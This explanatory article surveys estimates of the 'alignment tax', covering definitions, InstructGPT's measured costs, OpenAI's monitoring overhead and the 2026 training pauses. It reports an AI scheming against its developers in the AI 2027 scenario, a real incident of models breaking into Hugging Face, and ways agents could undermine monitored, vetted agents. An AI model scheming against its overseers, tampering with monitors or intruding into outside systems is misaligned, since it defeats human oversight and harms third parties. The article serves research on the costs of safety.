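# Published estimates and pledges of what it costs to align advanced AI

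## What a figure for the cost of alignment can mean

AI alignment is the effort to make an AI system reliably pursue what its developers intend. It takes researchers, money, time and compute (the computing capacity that companies use to develop, train and run their systems), and it may make the finished system less capable. Researchers call these extra resources and any lost capability, measured against an unaligned system of the same kind, the alignment tax. Its size matters mostly because companies compete. If alignment adds a little to the cost of a system, most developers will probably pay for it. If it multiplies the cost by ten, some will not, and they may take customers from the developers who do.

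The percentages people give for the cost of alignment mostly can't be ranked by size, because they are percentages of different things and describe different facts. A researcher guesses how much longer an aligned system will take to build, a group of scientists asks companies to put a third of their research budgets into safety, and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, pledges 20 percent of its compute.

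### The alignment tax

The computer scientist Paul Christiano introduced the term "alignment tax" in a 2019 talk at EA Global, a conference of the effective altruism movement. Wiktionary lists the talk as the earliest known use and adds that Christiano attributed the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and AI researcher. Christiano saw a tension between having an AI that robustly tries to do what its user wants and having one that is competent. He used the term for the gap between the two, or "that cost that I incur if I insist on alignment".

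Later definitions are broader. *Alignment Tax*, markovial's reference entry on the research site Alignment Forum, warns that the word "tax" can mislead, since the cost includes developers' time, extra compute and lost performance as well as money. With no tax, an aligned system performs as well as an unaligned one, so nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned one. With the maximum tax, aligning a system destroys all of its performance, leaving a choice between unaligned AI and no benefit from AI at all. Markovial expects the actual tax to fall somewhere between these extremes. *Pop culture alignment research and taxes* (2022) instead puts the upper end at infinity, which corresponds to a problem that nobody can solve, whatever resources they use.

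An alignment tax of 100 percent can mean two different things. If the tax is the fraction of performance lost to alignment, 100 percent is the worst case, because no performance is left. If it is the extra cost as a percentage of the ordinary cost, the aligned system costs twice as much, which is expensive but may well be affordable.

According to the Effective Altruism Forum's *Alignment tax*, Christiano also distinguished between paying the tax and reducing it. People can get the tax paid by persuading individual developers or by coordinating so that whole groups pay. They can reduce it by advancing algorithms that are easier to align or by making existing algorithms easier to align. If they reduce it, earlier estimates go out of date, because the cost depends on which methods are available when somebody builds the system.

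Robin Young, a computer scientist at Cambridge, objects that researchers use the term loosely for any loss of capability and have never defined it mathematically. Young (2026), in *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, offers a definition. A language model represents what it processes as long lists of numbers, which one can treat as points in a space with many dimensions. Young assumes that safety corresponds to one direction in this space, a vector *v* of length one, and that each capability corresponds to a direction of its own. The capability directions together span a subspace *C*. The tax rate τ is the squared length of the part of *v* that lies inside *C*:

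τ = ‖P_C *v*‖²

Here P_C is the projection onto *C*. At τ = 0, the safety direction is at right angles to every capability, and training can push the model along it without changing any of them. At τ = 1, the safety direction lies entirely inside *C*, and any push towards safety changes at least one capability. If training can shift the model's internal state by at most a distance *B*, the largest safety gain with no change in capability is *B*√(1 − τ). At τ = 0.36, for instance, this is 80 percent of the largest gain possible when capabilities are allowed to change.

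This is much more precise than ordinary usage, but squaring removes the sign. A safety direction that coincides with a useful capability gets a rate of 1, the same as one that points the opposite way, even though pushing along the first would make the model both safer and more capable. (Young treats that case separately, as a negative tax.) The rate also covers only performance, leaving out salaries, compute and delay, which most published figures are about.

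### Performance, development and time

The most useful division of the alignment tax is in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (Leike, 2022), which separates performance taxes, development taxes and time-to-deployment taxes. Jan Leike worked on alignment at OpenAI when he wrote it.

A performance tax is a loss of ability compared with an unaligned baseline. Leike's example is InstructGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3 that OpenAI trained with human feedback to follow instructions. During training, the first version's scores fell on some standard tests of question answering and translation. OpenAI recovered most of the loss by mixing some of the original training data back in.

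Test scores are hard to compare with money, so Leike suggests measuring the tax by how much extra compute the aligned model needs, when it answers questions, to match the unaligned model's score. If it needs *T* percent more, the tax is *T* percent. This puts a price on the tax, though a separate one for each capability, and it assumes that extra compute can restore the lost performance.

The measured tax also depends on the choice of test. Most of OpenAI's customers preferred InstructGPT to unaligned models of similar size, because a model not trained to follow instructions is hard to get useful work out of. Measured by customer preference, the tax was negative. Leike also gives an example in the other direction. OpenAI launched its image generator DALL·E 2 with cautious safety restrictions that got in the way of some legitimate uses, and two competitors with fewer restrictions attracted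 more users. Leike grants that the competitors differed in other ways and that this is only a correlation. A standard benchmark may well not capture either effect.

A development tax is the effort and expense of doing the alignment work. For InstructGPT, it included the researchers' time, compute, writing the training software, and hiring and managing the people who rated answers. Leike observes that most of this did not depend on the size of the model. The same alignment effort is therefore a smaller share of the cost of a larger model, so the percentage can fall from one generation to the next even if the effort stays the same.

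A time-to-deployment tax is the time it takes to align a trained model well enough to release it. OpenAI, for example, had to collect prompts and demonstrations, train the main model on them, collect human comparisons between answers, train a second model to predict those comparisons, train the main model against the second, and then have people evaluate the result. Most of these steps can't start until the previous one is finished, and each needs some debugging.

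Daniel Kokotajlo's *Three kinds of competitiveness* (2020) had drawn similar distinctions two years earlier, between how well a system performs, how much it costs to build and run, and how soon it can exist. Which of these matters most depends on how AI develops. If AI systems past some threshold improve so quickly that the first project to cross it gains control over everyone else, a project whose system is twice as capable at half the price still loses if it arrives 100 days late. In a gradual takeover of the economy over decades, price matters a great deal and the delay hardly at all. Leike makes a related point about AI systems that do alignment research themselves. Because they aren't competing for customers, a heavy performance tax on them could be tolerable where a long delay would not be.

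A single percentage can't fully describe the alignment tax, because a method could add little to the budget and still delay release by a year.

### Needed, promised and spent

A percentage can describe how much alignment requires, how much someone has pledged to it, or how much someone spends on it. These amounts differ more often than one might expect.

How much investment alignment needs is a technical question whose answer nobody can look up, and the answer is probably not a single number. *Safety tax functions* (Owen Cotton-Barratt, 2024) treats the safety investment a dangerous technology requires as a function of how capable the technology is. Some problems, such as correcting errors in a noisy signal, have a solution that engineers find once and can then apply with little further investment. Others, such as computer security, grow along with the technology, because new infrastructure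 keeps opening new routes of attack. Most problems are a mixture. Cotton-Barratt expects the required investment to start low while the technology is weak, rise to a peak, and settle at a lasting level once people have done the research. For AI, he guesses that the peak comes when systems are mildly to moderately superintelligent. The requirement also depends on how much risk people will accept, since more investment can usually reduce the risk. An estimate of what is needed is therefore incomplete unless it includes a level of capability and a level of risk.

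A promise describes what an organization intends to do. It may rest on an estimate of what is needed, but it may equally reflect what the organization can afford, what its staff have asked for or what looks good in an announcement. Calls for a fixed share, such as the one for a third of research budgets, express an opinion about what companies ought to spend, which may or may not be based on a calculation of what the problem requires.

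Spending figures measure what goes into alignment, not the results. A company could spend a third of its budget on alignment and fail, because the problem required more or because the money went to the wrong research, while another could succeed by spending 1 percent. Even success is weak evidence that a company spent enough. *Pop culture alignment research and taxes* gives the example of a system that works 99 percent of the time and fails badly in the remaining 1 percent. If the failure happens not to occur, that doesn't show that it was right to skip the precautions. The true cost of alignment becomes clear only in retrospect, if at all.

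The amount alignment requires is also an unreliable guide to what companies will spend on it. Leike argues that companies in a competitive market can't afford a large tax unless somebody enforces the same standard on all of them, so they might knowingly spend far less than the problem requires. He also considers a problem that could be solved permanently for a total cost of *X*, when humanity could raise at most *Y* before it was too late. Success then depends on whether *Y* is larger than *X*. Knowing *Y* doesn't help with finding *X*, which is the hard part.

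### A percentage of what?

The base of a percentage is the total it is taken from. For AI companies, the base might be all compute, only the compute for research and development (R&D), the R&D budget in money, the number of researchers, or the computing capacity the company had secured by a certain date. The percentage for the same company can differ considerably depending on the base, since a team of theorists, for example, needs many salaries and few chips.

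The cost of alignment can also be stated as a share or as an overhead. A share is a percentage of the total, while an overhead is an extra cost as a percentage of the work it is added to. Most definitions of the alignment tax treat it as an overhead. Cotton-Barratt's "10% safety tax" means 10 dollars on safety for every 100 on capabilities, which is about 9 percent of the two together. In general, an overhead of *h* is a share of *h*/(1 + *h*). The two are nearly equal at small values, but the gap widens as the overhead grows: an overhead of 100 percent is a share of 50 percent, and an overhead of 900 percent is a share of 90 percent. A company that spends a third of its research money on safety and the rest on capabilities has an overhead of 50 percent.

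An overhead may also apply to only part of the work. *Can the Safety Tax Be Highly Concentrated?* proposes keeping very expensive, carefully vetted AI agents for the few tasks that could lead to catastrophe. If these agents cost 100 times as much and handle 0.1 percent of a system's actions, the cost of the whole system rises by roughly 10 percent. Both "a 100-fold tax" and "a 10 percent tax" would then accurately describe the policy. The calculation assumes that all actions would otherwise cost about the same, and the proposal requires someone to identify the dangerous tasks in advance.

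Such figures can differ widely. Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 units of compute and uses 600 for R&D and 400 to serve customers. Its managers report that safety research gets 6 percent of R&D compute, and that safety checks add 20 percent overhead to one R&D project that uses 150 units. Outside critics want safety research to get a third of R&D compute.

| Figure | Units of compute | Percent of R&D compute | Percent of all compute |
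|---|---|---|---|
| 6 percent of R&D compute | 36 | 6 | 3.6 |
| 20 percent overhead on 150 units of work | 30 | 5 | 3 |
| One third of R&D compute | 200 | 33.3 | 20 |

The 20 percent overhead is the smallest amount in the table. Twenty percent of the laboratory's total compute is 200 units, which is nearly seven times as much and equal to a third of its R&D compute. The date on which total compute is measured also matters. If the laboratory promises a fifth of its current compute and then doubles its capacity, the promised 200 units are only 10 percent of the new total.

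The last difficulty is deciding what to count. Safety research is work meant to make models less dangerous, including alignment but also, for instance, tests of whether a model could help somebody build a weapon. The alignment tax in Christiano's sense is narrower. The chart from his talk, which he posted as *AI alignment landscape* (Christiano, 2019), splits the task of making AI go well into making it aligned, making it competent and coping with its impacts. In a comment on the post, the alignment researcher Rohin Shah points out that the tax applies to alignment but not to competence. Shah expects that coping with the impacts will also take extra work, though perhaps not of a technical kind.

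Companies differ in what they count as alignment, and some work is hard to classify because it has more than one purpose. Training a model to follow instructions, for example, makes it both better aligned and easier to sell. Suppose the 36 units in the invented laboratory all go to alignment research, and another 90 units of R&D compute go to testing for dangerous capabilities and blocking misuse. The laboratory could truthfully report that 6 percent of its R&D compute goes to alignment, or that 21 percent goes to safety.

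## Researchers' estimates of the size of the tax

Researchers who estimate the alignment tax mostly have to guess, because the systems they worry about don't exist yet. Some of their numbers are forecasts, some are limits on what a company could afford, and some are values chosen to keep an example simple. Readers can easily mistake an example for an estimate when it is quoted out of context.

### What a competitive market would bear

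In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike suggests that a performance tax of even 10 percent might be prohibitive for companies that sell access to language models. He measures this tax in extra compute, so a 10 percent tax makes each answer about 10 percent more expensive to produce. Customers who use a model through an API can easily switch to a competitor, and Leike thinks a company that stays 10 percent more expensive than its rivals could lose many customers in the long run.

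This is a tentative threshold for how large a tax is tolerable. Leike gives no data on how customers respond to prices, and his argument assumes that competitors start from about equally capable models. A company whose model was well ahead of the others could presumably charge more, at least for a while. Leike also notes that even a company with no rivals loses revenue each day it delays a model to align it, if customers would have paid for the unaligned version.

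Leike sets no such limit for development or time, but his "pretty rough" guess is that developing InstructGPT cost 5 to 20 percent as much as developing GPT-3. Since most of that effort didn't depend on the model's size, the same work would come to only 0.5 to 2 percent for a model that cost ten times as much to develop. Leike doubts that companies will hold the effort constant, because a company that has spent more on a model can justify a larger team to align it.

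The alignment work on GPT-3 took about nine months. By the time Leike wrote, OpenAI could produce a fairly good model within three months because it could reuse much of the data and code. He warns against extending this trend, because at some point models will become too capable for the existing techniques and people will struggle to judge the models' work. He expects that developers will then need AI assistance to evaluate it, and the infrastructure for that was still under development. The three-month figure therefore applies to repeating a known method and is weak evidence of how long a new one would take.

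Two other percentages in the post are purely illustrative. If a model always has to produce two answers and keep the better one, Leike counts a tax of 100 percent. If it has to produce four answers on 10 percent of tasks, he counts 40 percent. By his own definition only the extra compute matters, and three of the four answers are extra, so the second figure should be 30 percent. (It would be 40 if the four answers came on top of an ordinary first attempt.)

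### AI systems that do alignment research

Leike's limit doesn't apply to AI systems that do alignment research, because they don't have to win customers. Suppose that, without any tax, the compute for automated alignment work on a new AI system would cost 1 percent as much as developing the system. A tax of 1,000 percent would raise that to 11 percent. For a system that costs $1 billion to develop, that is $110 million instead of $10 million, which a developer could probably afford.

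He concludes that a tenfold or even a hundredfold performance tax could be acceptable, depending on the numbers. If the untaxed alignment work cost 1 percent as much as the system, a tenfold tax would raise that to 10 percent, and a hundredfold tax would make the work as expensive as the system itself. A hundredfold tax would keep the cost near 10 percent only if the untaxed work cost about 0.1 percent.

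A hundredfold tax is easier to defend if researchers need to find a permanent solution only once. In that case, the tax changes the outcome only if the cost without it was already close to the most humanity could raise in time. Otherwise, reducing the tax mostly saves money.

The 1 percent figure is invented, and the result depends almost entirely on it. If the untaxed work cost 20 percent as much as development, the same 1,000 percent tax would raise its cost to 220 percent of development. The example also assumes that the tax stays roughly level from one generation of AI to the next. Leike notes that it would otherwise compound. If it rose from 1,000 to 10,000 percent, for instance, even work with an untaxed cost of 1 percent would cost slightly more than developing the system.

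### Years and months

Other estimates put the cost in units of time.

One proposal defines the alignment tax as one length of time divided by another. The first is the number of years humanity would need to build an aligned artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly an AI that can do most intellectual work) if nobody built one before being more than 95 percent confident it was safe. The second is the number of years until somebody builds AGI in the world as it is. A ratio of 1 means alignment causes no delay, and a ratio of 2 means it doubles the wait.

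The proposal includes a rough guess at the ratio different groups believe in. It puts the ratio at about 1 for machine learning researchers who consider alignment trivial, 1.1 to 1.5 for laboratories such as OpenAI and DeepMind, and 2 or more, with some chance of a much larger number, for many researchers at organizations like the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long been pessimistic about alignment. These figures are one person's reading of the groups' general attitudes, and the groups did not calculate them.

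The ratio is awkward because it depends on how soon AGI would arrive anyway. A ratio of 1.5 means five extra years if AGI is ten years away, but one extra year if it is two years away. If alignment instead needs five extra years regardless, the ratio is 1.5 when AGI is ten years away and 3.5 when it is two years away, although the alignment problem is no harder.

The definition has the advantage of including a level of risk, which most figures for the tax leave out. The ratio would presumably be lower, perhaps much lower, for 80 percent confidence than for 95 percent.

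A more recent estimate is in months. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* summarizes a plan for a responsible AI company with limited time, which the roadmap calls Plan C. The company leads the field, and its managers are willing to take very costly steps against an AI takeover, such as slowing down for several months. Competitors would overtake it within 1 to 12 months. (In Plan D, by contrast, the safety team may be unable to stop its own company from training more capable systems.)

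Under Plan C, the company keeps developing AI until its systems are capable enough to take over both AI R&D and safety research. It then pauses and uses most of its lead to make them trustworthy before handing them the management of further AI development. It keeps the rest of its lead in reserve so that the AI systems can also proceed carefully. The company pauses this late because more capable systems speed up safety research more. The amount of alignment work done in a month of delay therefore depends on when the delay happens, and a month at this stage could contain more research than a year would have at an earlier one.

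The 1 to 12 months are an assumption about how much time the company has. The roadmap describes the resources available in Plan C, including this time, as insufficient for a high degree of safety, and a takeover by misaligned AI as arguably the most likely outcome. This suggests that the required delay is probably longer than a year, at least with the other resources a single company could bring. The roadmap is labeled a very rough draft and gives no figure for that delay. It recommends what to do with limited resources, and predicts that companies will in practice do something much less reasonable.

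The roadmap also describes two more extreme options. In one, a company would stop making its systems more capable, let competitors overtake it, and spend 100 percent of its resources on safety, hoping that the next leader would use the results. The roadmap describes this as politically unlikely inside a company.

Another option is to emulate human brains on computers, so that people could work at the speed of AI without having to trust its judgment. The roadmap estimates that this could be done three to five years after fairly powerful AI becomes available, with a huge effort that might cost trillions of dollars. It gives these numbers with very low confidence and describes the option as almost hopeless under Plan C.

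The size of the tax would still matter after the company had handed over to its AI systems. If the tax turned out to be small, the company could give its alignment method to competitors and expect them to use it. If the tax stayed large, competitors in a hurry would refuse the method, and the company would have to stay ahead of them despite a tax they avoided, or stop them through regulation or sabotage.

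### The endings of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed story about a company choosing whether to accept the tax. It is a month-by-month scenario about a fictional AI company called OpenBrain, whose researchers find signs in the autumn of 2027 that their best system, Agent-4, is working against them. In one ending, the company applies quick fixes and keeps racing, and AI eventually kills nearly everyone. In the other, it slows down, shuts Agent-4 off and builds a more transparent system.

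Most of the scenario's compute figures are for AI research in general. In June 2027, OpenBrain uses 6 percent of its compute to run 250,000 copies of an earlier system, Agent-3, and 25 percent for experiments. Neither figure separates alignment from capabilities research.

In a footnote on monitoring, which is one part of safety, *AI 2027* calculates that with 1 percent of its total compute, the company could check a tenth of Agent-4's forward passes (single runs of the network, of which a long answer needs many). This assumes that the monitor uses a tenth as much compute as Agent-4, and it is correct only if Agent-4 uses practically all of the company's compute. If Agent-4 used 6 percent, as the Agent-3 copies did in June, checking every pass would take just 0.6 percent, so 1 percent would be more than enough. Even full monitoring might not help much. In the story, copies of Agent-3 already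 read every line of code, but Agent-4 is much smarter than they are.

More compute would also do little to help OpenBrain's alignment team. The company has about ten people with at least a year's experience in aligning superhuman AI, assisted by many copies of Agent-3. They can run experiments quickly, but they can't trust Agent-3 to tell a good solution from one that only looks good, so human judgment limits their progress. In the slowdown ending, the company brings in several dozen outside researchers, which multiplies its total expertise by five.

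That ending also contains something close to an estimate of a performance tax. Agent-4 could speed up AI research 70-fold, while its more transparent replacement, Safer-1, manages 20-fold. Safer-1 therefore needs three and a half months for research that Agent-4 would finish in one. OpenBrain loses its two-month lead over its Chinese rival, but by February 2028 a successor speeds up research 200-fold and OpenBrain is slowly pulling ahead again. This fits Owen Cotton-Barratt's *Safety tax functions*, which describes a safety tax that rises to a peak and then falls. OpenBrain can withstand the peak partly because the US government arranges for it to buy most of the compute of five American competitors, raising its share of the world's AI compute from 20 to 50 percent. A company without that help might not catch up.

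Kokotajlo and colleagues intended the scenario as a forecast and wrote the race ending as the most plausible continuation. For the slowdown ending, they started from the same point and looked for the most likely way that humans could stay in control. The fall from 70-fold to 20-fold is therefore part of a story in which alignment succeeds, not the fall they expect success to require. They also think that AI could advance up to about five times faster or slower than in the scenario.

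In July 2025 they updated their forecasting model, which moved the median date for an AI that outperforms the best human programmers to a year and a half later. In November they added a note that 2027 had been their most likely year for AGI at publication, and that their medians had been somewhat later. They had never recommended the "slowdown" ending, and had promised separate policy proposals. In July 2026 Kokotajlo's team, the AI Futures Project, released a follow-up called Plan A. *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes it as being about what people would have to do to look back on the transition to advanced AI with pride.

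### Concentrating the tax on dangerous tasks

Leike's 10 percent limit assumes that a company pays the tax on everything its models do. In *Can the Safety Tax Be Highly Concentrated?* (June 2026), Ozzie Gooen considered a company that reserves its expensive agents for the less than 1 percent of tasks that carry a risk of catastrophe. He argued that this would largely answer the usual objection to expensive safety measures, that competitors will undercut whoever pays for them.

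If all tasks originally cost the same and a fraction *p* of them become *k* times as expensive, the total cost rises by a fraction *p*(*k* − 1) of the original. For example, if 1 percent of tasks become ten times as expensive, the total rises by 9 percent, because 100 tasks that used to cost 100 units now cost 99 + 10 = 109.

| Share of tasks with expensive treatment | Rise in total cost at 10 times the price | Rise in total cost at 100 times the price |
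|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percent | 0.9 percent | 9.9 percent |
| 1 percent | 9 percent | 99 percent |
| 5 percent | 45 percent | 495 percent |

Gooen's example, a hundredfold cost on 0.1 percent of tasks, gives a total tax just below Leike's limit. The same increase on 1 percent of tasks would nearly double the total cost. "Less than 1 percent" covers both cases, so the proposal could be cheap or very expensive depending on what share of tasks is dangerous. Gooen's numbers are illustrations and don't come from data on what AI agents do. He concludes that a tenfold or hundredfold tax might be acceptable. Leike gives the same range, but only for research systems.

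The extra money could pay for checks on the agent while it works, of the kind Redwood Research has studied, or for separate models that developers have vetted more heavily. Gooen also suggests using the expensive agents to provide training signals for other models. This might make the ordinary agents safer too, and the company would pay for it during training instead of on every task.

All of this requires somebody to identify the dangerous tasks first. Gooen thinks some are fairly obvious, such as developing and deploying the most capable AI models, or moving a large company's database. He expects customers would choose expensive agents for some of their most important work even without being told to. Companies could also reorganize their work so that the dangerous part is small. They already do this with bank accounts, which a few trusted employees can access directly while everyone else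 has to send a request.

In a comment on *Can the Safety Tax Be Highly Concentrated?*, a reader asked what the top percentage of tasks was a percentage of. If it meant risk, the reader pointed out, companies already check every prompt for dangerous uses with classifiers, and already put more controls on more capable models. The reply was that these classifiers mainly refuse openly hazardous requests, such as how to build a bomb. The proposal is about tasks where a mistake would be very damaging, such as work on a production database, especially one belonging to a nuclear weapons program.

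Sorting tasks by how much damage a mistake could do is probably feasible in many cases, but small sorting errors can greatly increase the cost. Suppose that one task in 1,000 is dangerous, and that a filter catches 90 percent of the dangerous tasks but also flags 1 percent of the harmless ones. The filter sends about 1.1 percent of all tasks to the expensive agents, and most of these are false alarms. If the expensive agents cost a hundred times as much as the cheap ones, using them for the flagged tasks raises the total cost by about 108 percent, compared with about 10 percent if the sorting were perfect. A tenth of the dangerous tasks still go to the cheap agents.

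The dangerous tasks may also be larger than average. AI development is one of Gooen's main examples of such tasks, and in *AI 2027* the Agent-3 copies that do this work use 6 percent of the company's compute. If all of that work became ten times as expensive, the company's compute costs would rise by 54 percent. To avoid this, the company would have to separate the few critical decisions in AI development from the routine programming around them.

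The proposal also requires the cheap agents to be safe enough on everything else. Gooen accepts that risk might be spread so widely that nobody could concentrate the safety measures. He doesn't expect this, given decent efforts, but says he could be convinced otherwise. The comparison with bank accounts supports him where harm requires a permission that someone can withhold, such as access to money or to a database. It supports him less if the cheap agents are working against the company, since they could do damage through work that looks routine. For instance, an agent that maintains the software the expensive agents depend on might be able to change the information they receive. The company would then have to treat that maintenance as critical too, along with anything else that could affect the expensive agents, and the critical share might not stay below 1 percent.

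## Costs measured on systems already built

InstructGPT is one of the few systems whose developer has published how much compute alignment took. Jan Leike guessed that aligning it, including people's time, cost 5 to 20 percent as much as developing GPT-3. The compute alone comes to a much smaller percentage.

### InstructGPT's training compute

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, measured compute in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is the work of a machine that does a million billion calculations per second for a whole day. Training GPT-3 took 3,640 of them. To turn the largest GPT-3 model into InstructGPT, OpenAI first trained it to imitate answers that contractors had written, and then used reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error in which the model gets a reward for answers people would probably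 prefer. The imitation stage took 4.9 petaflop/s-days and the reinforcement learning took 60:

(4.9 + 60) / 3,640 ≈ 1.8 percent

This slightly overstates the total for the two stages, because the 4.9 figure is for a comparison model that went through the contractors' answers 16 times. The final model started from a separate version that went through them only twice. Reinforcement learning alone comes to 1.6 percent, so the total for both stages was probably between 1.6 and 1.8 percent.

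The figure leaves out pay for the roughly 40 contractors and the researchers, the failed and exploratory runs, and the training of the smaller model that predicted people's preferences. Ouyang and colleagues say that data collection and all the training runs, including the experimental ones, cost "a fraction" of what OpenAI spent on GPT-3, but they don't say what fraction. The 1.8 percent figure doesn't contradict Leike's guess, because most of the expense was apparently outside the final training runs.

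The cost of compute grows with the size of the model, even if the team and the data stay the same. OpenAI ran reinforcement learning for 256,000 episodes, each consisting of one prompt and one answer, on every size of model, and a larger model needs more compute for each episode.

### What InstructGPT lost and recovered

Ouyang and colleagues call the drop in InstructGPT's scores on public tests an "alignment tax". The table shows how much of the drop they reversed by mixing GPT-3's original training data back in. Scores are out of 100 for the largest model, with and without worked examples in the prompt. SQuADv2 and DROP test reading comprehension, and DROP also requires some arithmetic. In HellaSwag, the model picks the most sensible continuation of a text.

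| Test | Examples in the prompt | GPT-3 | Human feedback only | With original data mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 | Yes | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| SQuADv2 | No | 64.3 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| DROP | Yes | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| DROP | No | 27.5 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| French to English | Yes | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| French to English | No | 38.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| HellaSwag | Yes | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
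| HellaSwag | No | 78.1 | 74.3 | 80.7 |

With examples in the prompt, the fix recovered all of the loss on SQuADv2, more than all of it on HellaSwag, and about three quarters of it on DROP and translation. Without examples, it recovered only about 15 percent of the loss on DROP, which left the model 45 percent below GPT-3.

But classification and question answering made up only about 18 percent of what customers used OpenAI's models for, while brainstorming and open-ended writing made up about 57 percent. On customers' prompts, the contractors who rated the answers preferred the largest InstructGPT to the GPT-3 model of the same size 85 percent of the time. They even preferred an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to the GPT-3 with 175 billion. The small model needs roughly a hundredth of the compute for each answer, so the tax on this test was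 about minus 99 percent if measured in extra compute, as Leike suggests.

Mixing in the original data doubled the time that reinforcement learning took. If the compute doubled too, about 30 of the 60 petaflop/s-days, or 0.8 percent of GPT-3's training compute, went to restoring lost performance. OpenAI had also tried a remedy that needs less compute, penalizing a small model more heavily for drifting away from its starting point, but even a penalty 100 times the usual strength did not fully restore the scores. Mixing in the original data therefore turned part of the performance tax into a development tax, which the final scores alone don't show.

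### Compute spent after pre-training

InstructGPT's 1.8 percent was nearly all the compute OpenAI spent on the model after pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Post-training's share has since grown well beyond 2 percent, mainly because developers have scaled up reinforcement learning. By 2026, OpenAI was planning reinforcement learning runs so large that postponing one noticeably slowed the company's progress.

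The later stages of training were originally for alignment, but most of the new compute probably has another purpose, so this growth may not mean that alignment now costs more. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel pointed out to Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, that companies use reinforcement learning to teach models to work with Excel and PowerPoint and to navigate a web browser. Customers pay for these capabilities. Amodei replied that treating reinforcement learning as something different from pre-training was a red herring.

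If a company uses as much compute after pre-training as during it, and 5 percent of the later compute goes to alignment, then alignment gets 2.5 percent of all training compute. Counting everything after pre-training as alignment would put that share at 50 percent, twenty times too high.

The cost of alignment training is hard to separate from the cost of capability training, because the same run can serve both purposes. OpenAI now uses the same reinforcement learning to make its most capable models better at their tasks and to train them to be honest about their actions. Anyone dividing the cost would have to decide which part of a reward is for doing the task and which is for reporting it truthfully.

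### OpenAI's 20 percent for monitoring

Monitoring a model takes compute beyond what is used for inference, which means running the model to produce output. On August 18, 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* put the overhead of the company's new monitoring at "roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored". This is a rough average, because the overhead varies a lot between different kinds of training and evaluation.

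OpenAI requires the monitoring for reinforcement learning and evaluations in which a model uses tools, if the model is at least as capable as its Sol model. Since August 7, OpenAI has also required it whenever Astra, a stronger model that was unreleased at the time, runs with tools. The requirement doesn't cover pre-training, work without tools, or models weaker than Sol. Within reinforcement learning, it covers the inference in each round, when the model produces many attempts, but not the next step, when the developer's software adjusts the model based on the results.

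Fortune (2026) described the figure as a 20 percent compute burden on "aspects of training". A reader could easily conclude that training now takes a fifth more compute overall. *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* (Constantin, 2026) was closer to OpenAI's wording and applied the percentage only to what the system covers.

As a fraction of the company's whole compute, the overhead is 0.2 times the fraction that OpenAI monitors. If monitored inference were 10 percent of all compute, monitoring would add 2 percent, and if it were 40 percent, monitoring would add 8 percent. It would add 20 percent only if OpenAI did nothing except monitored inference. (OpenAI's 2023 pledge of 20 percent of its compute to alignment research shares the number with this estimate, but nothing else.)

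OpenAI bears the cost, and Constantin reports that the company says it won't bill customers for it. Leike's 10 percent limit on the performance tax therefore doesn't apply directly, because customers aren't billed for training runs or internal tests. The overhead still uses chips that could have run other experiments, which slows OpenAI's research. Customers may eventually notice that models arrive later or are weaker.

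OpenAI's figure is about twice the 10 percent that *AI 2027* assumed for full monitoring. It is the better guide to what monitoring costs today because it is an estimate for a system in use.

Neither number is the cost of alignment in the narrow sense. Monitoring helps a company notice when a model does something it shouldn't, and it can be worth the money even if the model's aims don't change. OpenAI lists monitoring, alignment and security as separate safeguards and gives a percentage only for monitoring.

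The post gives no figure for the rest, mentioning only "great cost and delays to frontier research." Outside experts told Fortune that OpenAI had probably spent $4 million to $15 million on compute to investigate a July 2026 incident in which its models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. That estimate covers a small part of the total, leaving out staff and the engineering work that followed. OpenAI's revenue from April to June was $6.7 billion, according to *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The high estimate of $15 million is about 0.2 percent of that revenue.

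### Delays at OpenAI and Anthropic

The delays of 2026 were probably more expensive than the compute, but harder to price.

OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. When it announced this on August 18, its largest planned run was still on hold, and it was using smaller runs to test its safeguards and gather evidence about the models' behavior. According to Fortune, other research and work on customer products continued. 刘 reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, still expected to release a new model soon and said the pause would affect later ones. The cost of the two-week pause would therefore be delays to releases months away, which outsiders can hardly distinguish from other delays.

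A month later the company stopped again. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reported on September 28 that OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models the week before and was holding back the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The article did not give the length of either delay, so the two weeks in August are only part of the time OpenAI lost in 2026.

Anthropic followed in November, when Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, announced that the company had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The delay does not affect models already on sale or, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January* (2026), the rest of Anthropic's research and development. Anthropic delayed the training to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the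 numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. Only part of the delay is therefore a cost of alignment, since even a perfectly aligned model would need protection from theft. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees to safety work.

These delays fall at different points in a model's development, so they measure different things. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic had held back the first version of Claude for roughly six months because it was unsure how safe the model was. The model was finished, so the company gave up whatever it could have earned from it during that time. Leike's time-to-deployment tax describes this kind of delay well. By contrast, a company that postpones pre-training has no finished model to sell yet, and it can use the chips for other work. The loss comes later, if every subsequent step moves back by the same six weeks.

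The cost of the delay depends mostly on what the new model would have earned. 刘 reports that Anthropic's revenue had reached an annual rate of more than $65 billion by the end of July. If the new model would have raised that rate by a tenth, a six-week delay would cost about $750 million. The tenth is invented, and Anthropic might make up some of the lost time. But $750 million is 50 times the highest estimate for the compute in OpenAI's investigation, so the delay would be the larger expense even if the model's effect on sales were much smaller.

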